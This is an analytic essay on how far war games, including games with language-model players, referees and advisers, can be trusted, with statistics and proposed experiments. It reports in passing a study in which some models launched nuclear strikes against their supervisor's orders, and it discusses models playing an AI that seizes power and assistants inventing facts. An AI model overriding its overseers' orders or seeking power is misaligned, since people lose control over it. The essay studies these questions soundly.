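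Newer models rarely choose to use nuclear weapons when asked a single question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2. In crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%. The researchers asked each question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions, so a single run is a poor guide to how a model behaves.

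These results are closer to Payne's than they look, because each game contains many decisions. His games averaged about 16 turns, or about 32 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 48% of games would include it. The rest of the gap could come from his scoring rule, his prompts or rivals that were also escalating.

Other games with AI players have ended less dramatically. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations that usually ended in a stalemate, a pause or bargaining, and in which nuclear use mostly stayed limited. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* cites a 2025 study of 12 models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

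### When Red had to win

League and Dawson had read Rivera's and Payne's work and expected their own AI players to escalate. In their game, Red and Blue were two nuclear-armed countries in a military crisis over an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players resolved the crisis without even a demonstration. In the third, League and Dawson gave Red the explicit aim of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

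The paper suggests that models escalate because of the goals a game sets, not because of a tendency in the models. The change between the second and third versions is some evidence for this, but there were only a few runs of each version. With one run of each, and a 50% chance of escalation whatever Red's goal, the same pattern would appear by luck one time in eight.

More runs would reduce the effect of luck, but they wouldn't explain Payne's result. His game set the players' goals and gave them a menu of moves, while League and Dawson's players wrote their moves in free text. Ten of the 30 options on Payne's menu involve nuclear weapons, so his players saw nuclear options every turn. The goals or the menu alone might have caused the escalation, or it might have taken both. A game in which players set their own goals but chose from a menu would help separate these possibilities, but neither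 study included one. The two games also differed in their scenarios and rules, and League and Dawson acknowledge that they don't know which difference mattered.

Separate evidence shows that the menu of options affects models' answers. In questions about arms control, Jensen and colleagues offered only two options, to cooperate or not, and two of the models chose not to cooperate about 70% of the time. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. The original menu had made them look more hostile to arms control than they were. The order of the options also affected one model, Llama, which picked the second arms control option 65% of the time although the order was random.

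### The texts or the game

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue instead that models learned to escalate from their training texts. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private meetings that no model has learned from. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both of the 2024 studies, had also suspected that the training texts were the cause. According to The Decoder, she told Politico that the AI "is always playing Curtis LeMay", the air force chief who took part in the SIGMA games.

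The training texts can't fully explain how the models behave. GPT-5.2 had the same training in all of Payne's games, yet its behaviour changed completely between scenarios. League and Dawson's players also changed their behaviour when Red received a goal. But the texts might explain what a model does once it has something to win. A model that had learned mainly from histories of successful compromise might have settled Red's border dispute without a war.

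League and Dawson propose an experiment with one fixed version of a model in one scenario. Players would either set their own goals or receive one, and would either write their moves or choose from a menu, which makes four versions of the game. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. With 75 runs of each version, luck would rarely make the rate of nuclear use differ by more than 16 percentage points between any two versions. If nuclear use were common only when players received a goal, the game's structure would be the main cause. If it were common in all four versions, the cause would more likely be the model or the scenario.

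Every run would use a model with the same training, so this wouldn't test Panda and Reddie's explanation directly. To test it, researchers could give two copies of the model extra training, one on texts about de-escalation and the other on texts about deterrence, and have both play all four versions. If the copy trained on de-escalation used nuclear weapons much less often, that would show that the texts matter. If both played alike, that would count against the explanation, unless the extra training was too small to make a difference.

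### A thousand runs of one model

If a model used nuclear weapons in 60% of runs of a game, a thousand runs would be enough for researchers to estimate its rate to within about three percentage points. But if real leaders in the same position would use them only 10% of the time, treating the model's rate as theirs would be wrong by 50 points, and another thousand runs wouldn't reduce that error. League and Dawson compare this to repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

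Human players are biased too, but their biases partly differ, so adding more players averages out some of the bias, whereas every copy of a model has the same biases. In League and Dawson's games about the Napoleonic Wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model was apparently repeating history, and running more games would presumably not have corrected this.

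A constant bias does less harm when researchers only want to compare two situations, because it affects both results equally. The Heritage Foundation (2026), an American think tank, made such a comparison when it used GPT-5.1 to simulate a conflict under several nuclear postures, including an expansion of American nuclear forces. But a model's bias may differ between the situations. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the two countries' policies, but repeating the questions can't show how much.

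Running models from several companies would reveal biases that only some of the models have, but not a bias they all share, and they have probably all learned from much the same books on strategy. To find a shared bias, researchers need to compare the models with something else, such as people playing the same game. When the game is about nuclear war, even that is only a partial check, because no two nuclear powers have fought such a war and the human players would be guessing too.

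Panda and Reddie therefore hold that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would fight a war. League and Dawson agree, but think such games are still worth playing because leaders will increasingly take advice from AI systems. If Arden's president relies on a model for advice, the designers would want to measure its tendency to recommend escalation, ideally using the same model and instructions as her staff.

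### A model as the referee

In other games, people play and a model decides what their moves achieve. Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* is a player's account of the first game of this kind on Providence, a platform built by the company ExpertTheory. Teams representing great powers faced a zombie outbreak. They negotiated with one another and wrote their moves in free text. Each turn, they received a private packet of results and invented news stories.

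The player leading the American team offered the states $3 trillion if they accepted federal authority, and asked ASEAN, an association of Southeast Asian countries, to form a joint taskforce. The stimulus ran into trouble, but ASEAN agreed. The African Union accepted a similar offer in the next turn. Both organisations might well have accepted in reality. But a model that tends to approve any friendly and detailed proposal would have given the same two rulings. The organisers could test for this by submitting a bad offer written in an equally friendly tone.

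Tests like this are much easier with a model than with a person, because a model can rule on the takeover of Apex a hundred times without remembering its earlier rulings. If it allows the takeover 40 times, the designers know that the game could easily have gone either way. They can also reword the president's order and see whether the number changes, though neither test shows that 40% is the right figure.

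Panda and Reddie would use models for supporting work, such as writing scenarios, preparing answers to players' likely questions, sorting the notes afterwards and helping the facilitator judge unusual moves. They argue that none of this requires a model to imitate human judgement. That is doubtful for judging moves, because whoever rules on the takeover has to predict whether Apex's engineers would resign.

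### Models as advisers

Snow Globe is a system for open-ended war games in which language models can advise players, act as rivals, write new events and judge outcomes. In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with American intelligence agencies, built it and tested it with the CIA. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes an April 2025 game in which six people worked out a response to an international crisis with the help of AI assistants running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The players could choose from six assistant personalities, including a Pacifist that preferred the least aggressive option and an Aggressor that preferred the most aggressive.

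Three-quarters of survey respondents said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. This is promising, because Schelling thought the purpose of games was to find such options. But three-quarters of the six players is not a whole number, so the figure probably means three of the four who answered. No group played without assistants, so the survey also can't show whether the assistants led to better decisions.

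Everyone who answered also agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate", although only one player, the most experienced with AI, had asked it for its sources. The assistants mixed real facts with invented details about the game's fictional countries. Brennan and colleagues see such invention as useful because a war game needs unplanned events, but a player could go back to work believing something the assistant had made up.

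An assistant's assigned personality may not work as intended either. In earlier tests, a small model called Mistral 7B often steered towards diplomacy even when its personality called for something else. If the Aggressor assistant keeps proposing talks, a player may conclude there are no good military options. Mistral 7B's behaviour is also further evidence that not all models lean towards escalation.

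### A model in the AI's role

Designers can also have a model play the advanced AI, a role that people such as Steven Adler have played in the AI Futures exercise. Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* lists a matrix game in which an AI plays an AGI. Neither a model nor a human player is a superintelligence, but a model has some advantages. Several copies with different instructions could play the many AI systems that one person now has to represent. A model could also try to persuade the president directly, so the facilitator would have to invent less about how persuasive an AI can be.

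The copies would still share the same biases, and their training texts probably include many stories about machines that turn on their makers. If a model playing Apex's system tried to seize power, it might be copying those stories, as a human player might copy *The Terminator*. If the designers tell the model to seek power, they may learn how it does so, but not whether it would have tried without being told. To study that, they would have to leave the goal out and check that nothing else in the prompt or the rules rewards a takeover.

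## Tests that separate a finding from an effect of the design

In the 43 games of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, no team put off deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even when the facilitator offered the choice. If real companies would behave the same way, governments can't leave the decision to them. But the players may have refused to wait only because of the game's design. The designers could find out with a series of tests, the shortest of which takes an afternoon and the longest perhaps a year.

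### Predictions and an afternoon with the rules

Before anyone plays, designers can write down what they expect. They can also give the rules and briefing sheets to a few people who won't take part, and ask them how many of the next ten groups will delay. If these readers all predict none because of the victory conditions, ten more games without a delay would teach the designers very little. If the readers expect four delays and there are none, the players have done something the readers didn't predict from the rules.

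Written predictions also make it harder for designers to decide afterwards what surprised them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that experts in international relations would have expected many, but not all, of the recurring patterns in the games. Readers could check this claim if a few such experts had written down their expectations in 2020.

The designers must also decide in advance what counts as a delay, because players of Intelligence Rising did sometimes hold back. The facilitators report that pausing AI development before the highest level often prevented a catastrophe, though they call such caution "perhaps less realistic". So their claim covers only teams that had a finished system and could deploy it. The most worried teams may have stopped before the facilitator had any reason to offer them a delay, in which case only the least cautious teams would have heard the offer.

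Next, the designers can trace the result to the rules. The study's table does this for most of its patterns, but the lack of delays in deployment comes up only in the discussion after the table. Several rules discourage waiting. Players learn the victory conditions from the introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, so they know from the start that they are competing. A team that waits in the last turn may never get another chance to deploy, and a team that waits earlier gives its rivals time to steal the system or attack.

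One rule works the other way, because a single unsafe system ruins the ending for everyone. A player who cared only about the ending would therefore let her rival go ahead alone. Nobody did, and the most likely explanation is that the players wanted to win. But we can't tell from the rules alone how much that mattered compared with other factors, such as the approaching end of the game.

### How much 43 games can show

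Teams might sometimes choose to delay even though none did in 43 games. If one team in fifteen would delay, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no delay in that many games. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of delay is 1 − 0.05^(1/43), or just under 7%. The true limit is probably a little higher, because a few games ended before anyone had built radically transformative AI, and the facilitator did not offer the choice in every game. If only 30 games count, the limit is 9.5%.

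Four games show much less. All four groups that played RAND's Robot Insurgency, the scenario that Smith and colleagues describe, wanted a better way to establish who was behind an attack. By the same method, this shows only that at least 0.05^(1/4), or about 47%, of such groups would want this. If half of all such groups did, there would still be a one in sixteen chance that all four groups wanted it.

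Both limits apply only to games with the same design and similar players. Another 43 games of Intelligence Rising without a delay would lower the 7% limit to about 3.4%. But if nobody waits because of the victory conditions, the extra games would only give a more precise measurement of the effect of those conditions.

### Changing one assumption and replaying

To learn whether a rule matters, designers have to change it and play the game again. Kwa's two sessions of the AI Futures exercise allow an informal comparison of this kind because the role of China differed between them. League and Dawson changed the goal they gave their AI players. Neither comparison had enough runs to rule out luck.

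In 2018, Andrew Reddie and colleagues argued for running war games as experiments, and in 2022 Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider made the case to scholars of international relations. But by 2026, most of the games presented as analytic that League and Dawson had reviewed for War on the Rocks had not adequately measured statistical significance, allowed for bias or run enough control games. They accept that the reasons are practical. Players' backgrounds and moods vary, every extra run costs money, and no budget would cover the experiments needed to account for everything at once.

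The best-known game to vary its assumptions systematically is about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran it 24 times. *Wargaming a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) groups the assumptions into three levels: the political decision to fight; mobilisation and rules of engagement; and the competence of the troops and the performance of particular weapons. The base scenario, which CSIS played three times, used the most likely value for each important assumption. The other runs changed the assumptions to produce pessimistic and optimistic cases and one in which Taiwan stands alone.

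Written rules, rather than an umpire's opinion, determined the results of combat. According to the text on The Republic of Agora, some of these rules relied on theoretical data about weapons, such as the number of ballistic missiles needed to cover an airport, and the team used the same rules in every run. So when a changed assumption led to a different result, the difference could not have come from a change in an umpire's opinion.

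In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian and Heginbotham report that the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion in most scenarios, but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. This result is stronger than the same result from 24 identical runs, because it holds across variations in many of the assumptions that a critic might dispute. But the share of scenarios won is not the probability of winning, because the team chose which scenarios to play. With more pessimistic ones, the same rules could have produced fewer victories.

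Twenty-four runs are also too few to show much. Three used the base scenario, and even if all three ended the same way, they would show only that this outcome has at least a 37% chance. The other 21 had to cover every changed assumption, so few assumptions could have been tested more than once or twice. The small number of runs matters less in a game about an invasion, where the result builds up from many separate battles and good and bad luck partly cancel out, than in Intelligence Rising, where one safety roll can decide the ending. Mark Cancian said at CSIS's *Report Launch* in July 2025 that the same researchers had again used repeated runs, playing a later game about a blockade of Taiwan 26 times.

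### Forty games about waiting

Nobody has published a comparable experiment on why teams in Intelligence Rising don't wait. It would need to vary at least whether deploying first wins the game and whether the facilitator offers a delay. The designers could run each of the four resulting versions ten times.

There is some reason to vary the prize for being first. Predd and colleagues found that players of RAND's Two Moonshots who believed in a lasting first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action. The researchers could not tell whether the belief caused the advice, because people who already favour aggressive policies may also find the belief easier to accept. If designers toss a coin to decide which groups play with the prize, the players' earlier opinions should be roughly the same in the groups with and without it.

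In the versions with a prize, the first team to deploy a safe system wins. In the others, the facilitator scores each team on how its country or company is doing two turns after the first deployment, no matter which team deployed. All forty games continue for those two turns, so that no one deploys just because time is running out. When a team's system is ready, the facilitator tells the team that it has a 70% chance of being safe and that each turn of further safety work would add ten percentage points. In half of the games she then asks whether the team wants to wait, and in the other half she says nothing more, though the rule sheet states that waiting is allowed. Someone who doesn't know which version a group played should decide from the written moves whether the group delayed deployment.

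The table gives some invented results, as the number of games out of ten in which a team waits.

| Prize, offer | Prize, no offer | No prize, offer | No prize, no offer | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 | The prize for being first stops teams from waiting |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | Without a prize, teams will wait, but only if somebody asks |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Another rule, or something about the players, stops them |
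| 7 | 1 | 8 | 2 | An offer is enough, so something else must have changed since the 43 games |

If the results looked like the top row, the original finding would be mainly an effect of the victory conditions. It could still be true of real companies, but only if they also expect a lasting reward for being first, which economists can study without a game. Results like the next row would be more useful to a government, which could require a company to stop and answer the question before it deploys. If teams refused to wait in all four versions, there would be more reason to worry about real companies, because two of the most obvious explanations would have failed.

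Other effects of the design would remain. League and Dawson point out that games give players a strong bias towards action, which real decision-makers don't have to the same degree. People who choose to play a game about transformative AI presumably want to see what happens when someone switches it on.

A well-funded organisation could run the experiment in not much more than a year. The 43 games took almost 200 hours, so forty of the same average length would take about 190. With ten players each, that is roughly 1,900 hours of players' time. By comparison, Girven reports that RAND's 52 Day After exercises took up more than 1,400 player hours in a year.

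Ten games per version are enough to detect only a large effect. Suppose teams waited in 2 of 10 games with a prize and 8 of 10 without one. If the prize made no difference, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. With 4 of 10 against 7 of 10, it would occur by chance about 37% of the time, so the designers would have learned almost nothing. Even if the true rates of waiting were 20% and 80%, ten games of each version would show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level only about 64% of the time.

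The designers could combine the games with and without an offer to get twenty games with a prize and twenty without. Those would almost always reveal an effect as large as 20% against 80%. But a difference of 8 of 20 against 14 of 20 would still arise by luck about 11% of the time. To reliably detect a difference between rates of 40% and 70%, the designers would need 40 to 50 games on each side.

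They could get closer to that number by skipping the early turns and starting every game when the first system is ready. If each shortened game takes ninety minutes, about 125 would fit in the same 190 hours. But players who have spent three hours building a system may be much less willing to set it aside than players who start with one, so the designers should play at least a few games in full to see whether skipping the early turns makes a difference.

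### A group that only talks

A few more groups could read the same briefing and discuss it for an hour instead of playing, then write down what they would do. The Intelligence Rising study had no such comparison, so it can't show whether players learned anything from the game that they would not have learned from a good discussion.

The comparison would be especially useful for studying the delay. If nobody waits in the games and nobody in the discussion groups would wait either, the designers could have got the same answer from discussion alone, with much less work. If eight of ten discussion groups say they would wait and no playing group does, playing changes what people decide. That result should worry a company that has promised to stop when its system looks dangerous, because it too made its promise before it had a system and a rival. The players might just have been carried away by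 the game, and the designers would need the versions without a prize to test this.

Discussion groups also help test findings that are lists, such as the capabilities that players want in RAND's exercises. If people who had only read the scenario listed the same capabilities, the two hours of role-play added nothing to the list, though officials may still have found the role-play good practice.

### A game by somebody else

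Another team designing a game on the same question would choose different roles, rules and odds, so a result that appears in both games is less likely to come from one designer's habits. RAND's Tsunami, published in October 2025, is the nearest thing to a second design for a game about rivalry between states over AGI. RAND built it to explore how national leaders make decisions about developing AGI and bringing it into their societies while also facing economic, military and cultural problems.

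If the leaders in Tsunami also press ahead, that would support the broad claim that rival states race. It would not support the narrower claim about a team with a finished system, because a leader who funds AGI research has not yet faced that team's decision. The designers of the two games would first have to compare how their rules reward being first. The agreement is good evidence if one game gives no special reward for being first and its players still won't wait. If both games reward being first, the two results come from the same test repeated.

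A mathematical model from the same RAND centre similarly suggests that incentives will favour faster development until states or companies can coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks. RAND acknowledges that the model doesn't capture the full complexity of a race. A model is a useful check on the games because it has no players who might get carried away. But its builders choose what each side gains by racing, and if they choose the same rewards as a game's designers, the two methods will probably produce similar results.

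Even when their rules differ, games about AI are less independent than one would expect from their number, because some of their funders have ties to the same movement. The Long Term Future Fund, which belongs to the effective altruism movement, paid for the first part of the Intelligence Rising study, and a private donor paid for the rest. RAND lists Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Longview, which all have ties to effective altruism, among the donors to its AGI centre. It also lists Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who co-founded the Cambridge centre where Avin works. Donors who worry about an AI race tend to fund people who share that worry, and those people are more likely to build a game in which a race can happen. None of this suggests that a donor asked for a particular result.

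The designers and players have also read many of the same things. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a RAND report on the theft of AI models when discussing thefts in their games, and their reading list includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, both well known among people who study AI risk. Axios thought the games had proved alarmed observers right, but some of those observers may have become alarmed by reading the same books.

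When the invented game that made cooperation a realistic option ended in a race, the probability that real actors would race rose from 50% to 75%. A second, fully independent game with the same result would raise it to 90%, while a copy of the first would leave it at 75%. If there is a 50% chance that the second game merely reproduces the first one's assumptions, the probability rises to about 81%. Agreement between AI games is therefore some confirmation, but much less than agreement between fully independent games would be.

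The lack of delays before deployment would be stronger evidence if it recurred in a game built by someone who expects companies to be careful, with different funding and players from a different profession. Insurers would be a good choice of players because they price risk for a living. Insurance companies arranged two of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, and if those games reached deployment, the insurers didn't delay it either. That would be slight evidence that the result doesn't depend on having players from the AI world, though the insurers played under the same victory conditions as everyone else.

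Disagreement between two teams' results can be more useful than agreement. If both teams disclose their assumptions, people can compare them one by one until they find the cause of the difference. The CSIS results differed from those of the Pentagon's classified games, and Cancian and colleagues include a section on why.

### Publishing the rules and every run

Publishing a war game's method costs little money, but organisations have other reasons to avoid it. Air & Space Forces Magazine called it unusual for CSIS to release its method along with its findings, because war games are often highly classified and their assumptions stay secret.

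The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that even people inside the Pentagon have trouble seeing one another's games. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) covers games meant for analysis, not teaching, and draws on records from 2017 to 2021. The Pentagon kept information about its games in separate systems that didn't share data, and no office oversaw all the games. An analyst might therefore never learn whether another team had played the same problem with different rules, and would struggle to have it played again. The Naval War College told GAO that it could meet only about 40% of the demand for its games.

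Officials and contractors told GAO that any war game is somewhat vulnerable to bias, for example when someone designs it to make a foregone conclusion likely. Some of the Pentagon's own gaming staff may want to spare their bosses embarrassment, and contractors have a financial reason to please their clients. After a game run by an aerospace company, officials at one military command wondered whether the company had used it to promote systems it was selling. Several organisations said they preferred government-owned software because they can see how it produces its results.

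GAO found ten sets of guidance on quality in use at the Pentagon, with 13 principles in common, so guidance was not the main problem. The Pentagon agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations. By December 2025, according to GAO, the Navy, the Air Force and the Space Force had acted on three, all about training and qualifications. The other seven remained open, including those on sharing data and on a common calendar of games. Training staff evidently proved easier than getting organisations to share their results. The Marine Corps had gone further on its own and planned to publish unclassified versions of its main game reports within 90 days.

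Most AI games involve no military secrets, so their organisers have less reason to withhold details. They could publish the rules, the briefing sheets, the odds behind each ruling and a short record of every run, including uneventful ones. To check the claim about delay, readers would need to know in which of the 43 games a team had a system ready, how the facilitator worded the offer, how many turns were left and why the team said it went ahead. The facilitators' 17 forms already describe how each game ended. If nearly all the offers in them came in the last turn, the players rarely had a real chance to wait, and the designers should fix that before they run the other forty games.

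## How well games have predicted what people and AI developers did

Most AI games end with events that haven't happened, so nobody can check their endings yet. But researchers have tested role-play on past disputes, and a few assumptions and patterns from the AI games can now be compared with events in 2025 and 2026.

In their description of Intelligence Rising, the game they designed, Avin and colleagues asked whether role-play works. Their main evidence was a set of older experiments on forecasting conflicts by Kesten Green, J. Scott Armstrong and a colleague.

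### Real disputes, acted out by students

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six real conflicts and disguised most of them so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Dutch artists wanted financial support from their government. American football players and team owners disagreed about revenue, and nurses and their managers disagreed about pay. An appliance maker wanted to sell through supermarkets, managers at British Steel were deciding whether to buy new plants, and a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a controversial drug.

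Participants chose from a list of three to six possible decisions for each conflict. One group of 290 people read the description and picked the decision they thought most likely. Twenty-one experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, did the same, using whatever they knew.

Another 933 people, mostly students, acted out the conflicts. In the sessions Green ran himself, each player read her own role before the description of the conflict, put on a name badge and met the others in character. In the nurses' dispute, a group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Both sides had to accept the mediator if they hadn't agreed within 30 minutes. At the end, usually within an hour, the players marked the decision their group had reached, or the one they thought it would have reached if they had run out of time.

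Random guesses would have been right 27% of the time. The people who only read the description were right 28% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the role-players 64%.

The drug company case was unusual because only the board took part and nobody played the consumers. It was also the only conflict where the game theorists were right more often than the role-players, by 84% to 76%. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, left it out because he had already argued that role-play works best for conflicts in which the parties interact. In the other five conflicts, the game theorists were right 28% of the time and the role-players 61%.

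*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) also dropped the drug company conflict and added three others: an employee's complaint about her pay grade, the telephone company Alltel's attempt to buy its rival CenturyTel, and a 1975 dispute over the water of the Euphrates in which Iraq and Syria massed troops. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight conflicts.

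| Conflict | Random guess | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Euphrates water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
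| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players did best in all eight conflicts. If they had been no better than the game theorists, the chance of this would have been one in 256. Green also checked each group's most common choice, which was correct in seven of the eight conflicts for the role-players and three for the game theorists.

Few people expected this result. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, police educators and others how accurate each method would be, the median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for novices acting out the roles.

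### Thinking about the roles is not enough

The role-players' better results don't seem to come only from being told to consider each side's point of view. Green and Armstrong tested this in *Role Thinking* (2011), using nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year university students to think about how each party would see the situation and then forecast the decision. The experts were right 31% of the time and the second-year students 33%, against 28% for guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

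This is good support for Schelling's view that a game needs separate decision centres. A person thinking alone about a pay dispute can imagine the union's demand and the employer's reply, but she apparently can't predict well where several rounds of replies will lead. This is also evidence against replacing a game with a discussion in which officials are asked to "think like Beijing".

The experiments also give weak evidence that students are acceptable as players. In eight of the 17 groups that played the steel case, Green gave some leading roles to people who described themselves as natural leaders or good with numbers. Five of those eight groups matched the real decision, as did five of the other nine. He also had two groups of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators play the nurses' dispute. Neither finished in an hour and a half, though both then picked the right outcome. These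 samples are too small to show that experience makes no difference. Experience may also matter more in games about AI, because most people know far more about pay disputes than about governing a country during an AI race.

### How far to trust the experiments

Eight conflicts is a small sample, however many people played them. It was also not a random sample, since a researcher had to find each conflict and get enough information to write it up. If it had been random, the true average accuracy of role-play would probably be between 45% and 79%.

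Some of the first study's critics thought Green had chosen conflicts that didn't suit game theory. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that their concerns did not threaten his conclusion. He then chose the three new conflicts to resemble those that game theorists had tried to forecast. The theorists' accuracy rose from 26% to 39%, but they got every forecast of the telephone takeover wrong and three-quarters of those about the Euphrates right.

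Green concedes that he may have tested game theorists rather than game theory, because there is no sign that they built formal models. They were also volunteers, and only 21 people sent forecasts after he wrote to 558 addresses for the first study. These problems make the comparison with game theory less impressive, though they don't make the role-players less accurate.

A more serious problem for war gamers is that most of the lists of possible decisions date from after the conflicts ended. A person who knows the answer will make sure the list includes it, and may describe it more carefully than the wrong answers. The descriptions of the conflicts could have a similar bias. Green interviewed the people involved in the employee's complaint, then tried out his material on it in ten simulations before the experiment. He might, without noticing, have sharpened a detail that pushed players towards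 the real outcome.

The readers saw the same descriptions and lists and on average did little better than chance, so the material didn't give the answer away to someone who only read it. But it could still have steered people who spent an hour acting on it, just as a briefing sheet can steer players of an AI game.

The evidence also comes from few researchers. Four of the first six conflicts, with most of their results, came from Armstrong's earlier work. Armstrong says he expected reviewers to reject Green's paper, so, with the editor's permission, he told Green that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to any substantive criticism. He also acknowledges that the researchers expected role-play to do best, and he asked for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work. In 2005 Green could still find no comparisons of these methods other than his own and Armstrong's.

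I still expect acting out a dispute to give better predictions than reading about it, because the gap was large and appeared in every conflict. I'm much less confident in the exact figure of 62%.

### A pay dispute is a favourable test

The conflicts Green studied were among the easiest real conflicts to simulate. Each had a few parties with known interests, one decision to make and a short list of possible outcomes. When the nurses and managers in a simulation agreed on a pay rise, that agreement was the result, and no facilitator had to judge its effects. In an AI game, the players make dozens of decisions over a simulated decade or more, and someone has to judge the effects of AI systems that have not been built.

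Errors also accumulate, because one wrong decision can change what happens next in the game. If a game had a 62% chance of reproducing each real decision, it would get five in a row right only about 9% of the time, and ten in a row less than 1% of the time. Taking the most common choice of several groups worked well for Green, but in an AI game the groups face different situations after the first turn, so their later choices can't be combined this way. Designers could start each turn for every group from the majority's previous choice, though players might resent having their decisions undone.

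This calculation is too pessimistic for results that don't depend on the exact sequence of events. If rivals race whether or not there is a crisis over Taiwan, a game can predict the race correctly even if it gets Taiwan wrong. That is a reason to look for patterns across runs rather than treat any single run as a forecast.

Green's players also had a different task, because he told them to stay in character and true to the description. In the early versions of Intelligence Rising, Avin and colleagues suggested that about one action in ten should be one the player thought had only a 10% chance of being taken, so that games would reach unlikely but important situations. In a game with forty actions, about four would be unlikely ones, and everything afterwards would build on them. Such a game is more like one draw from many possible futures than a best guess at the real one.

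### Why detailed futures seem too likely

In one free-form game in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in the game, unemployment was 17.1%, but people were mostly content because they received a universal basic income. Someone had developed AGI, and sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars.

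Each part makes the others easier to believe, since AGI explains the unemployment, which explains the basic income. But if AGI by 2035 had a 50% chance, and each of the other three developments had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6%. Adding a detail can't make a scenario more probable, because P(A and B) is never greater than P(A).

People often judge a more detailed story to be more likely, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an example. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended.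 The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%, although the second event could not happen without the first. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break that they might not have thought of by themselves.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that working through scenarios can similarly distort a whole set of forecasts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises in which people considered in detail several possible futures for countries including Canada. Each future seemed more likely as they thought about how it might happen, so they assigned too much probability to too many outcomes, and the total could exceed 100%. The people he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

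A player who has been through four AI games could overestimate how likely each ending is. She might give a 40% chance each to a treaty, a great-power war, rule by one company and an AI takeover. These add up to 160%, but if only one of the endings can happen, they should total no more than 100%. Levine argued in 1964 that acting out a scenario makes it feel probable.

Tetlock's and Green's findings are compatible because the two researchers measured different things. Tetlock asked people how likely various outcomes were after they had imagined them. Green recorded what groups decided, which didn't require players to estimate probabilities. So designers who want a forecast should count what players do across many runs and be wary of what players say afterwards about how likely the outcomes were.

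People can also wrongly dismiss a game's result. In the late 1990s the New Zealand electricity company Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of rival companies in a new market. The executives' behavior in the game was so different from how they thought companies would and should behave that Contact ignored the result. One of its managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future" and that ignoring it had been costly. This is only one anecdote, and a company whose role-play had been wrong would have had no reason to mention it.

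### Two forecasts about the speed of AI

Intelligence Rising's designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and later decided that the game had been closer to reality than their own estimates. To check this, an outsider would need to know when teams reached each level of the technology tree in the 43 games. Even then the check would be partial, because a game from 2020 that covered ten years would end in 2030, so only its early turns can be compared with events.

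If the designers are right, their success is little evidence that games are a good way to forecast. The designers, not the players, set the pace of progress. They made it faster for effect, which brought it closer to the real pace because they had underestimated progress.

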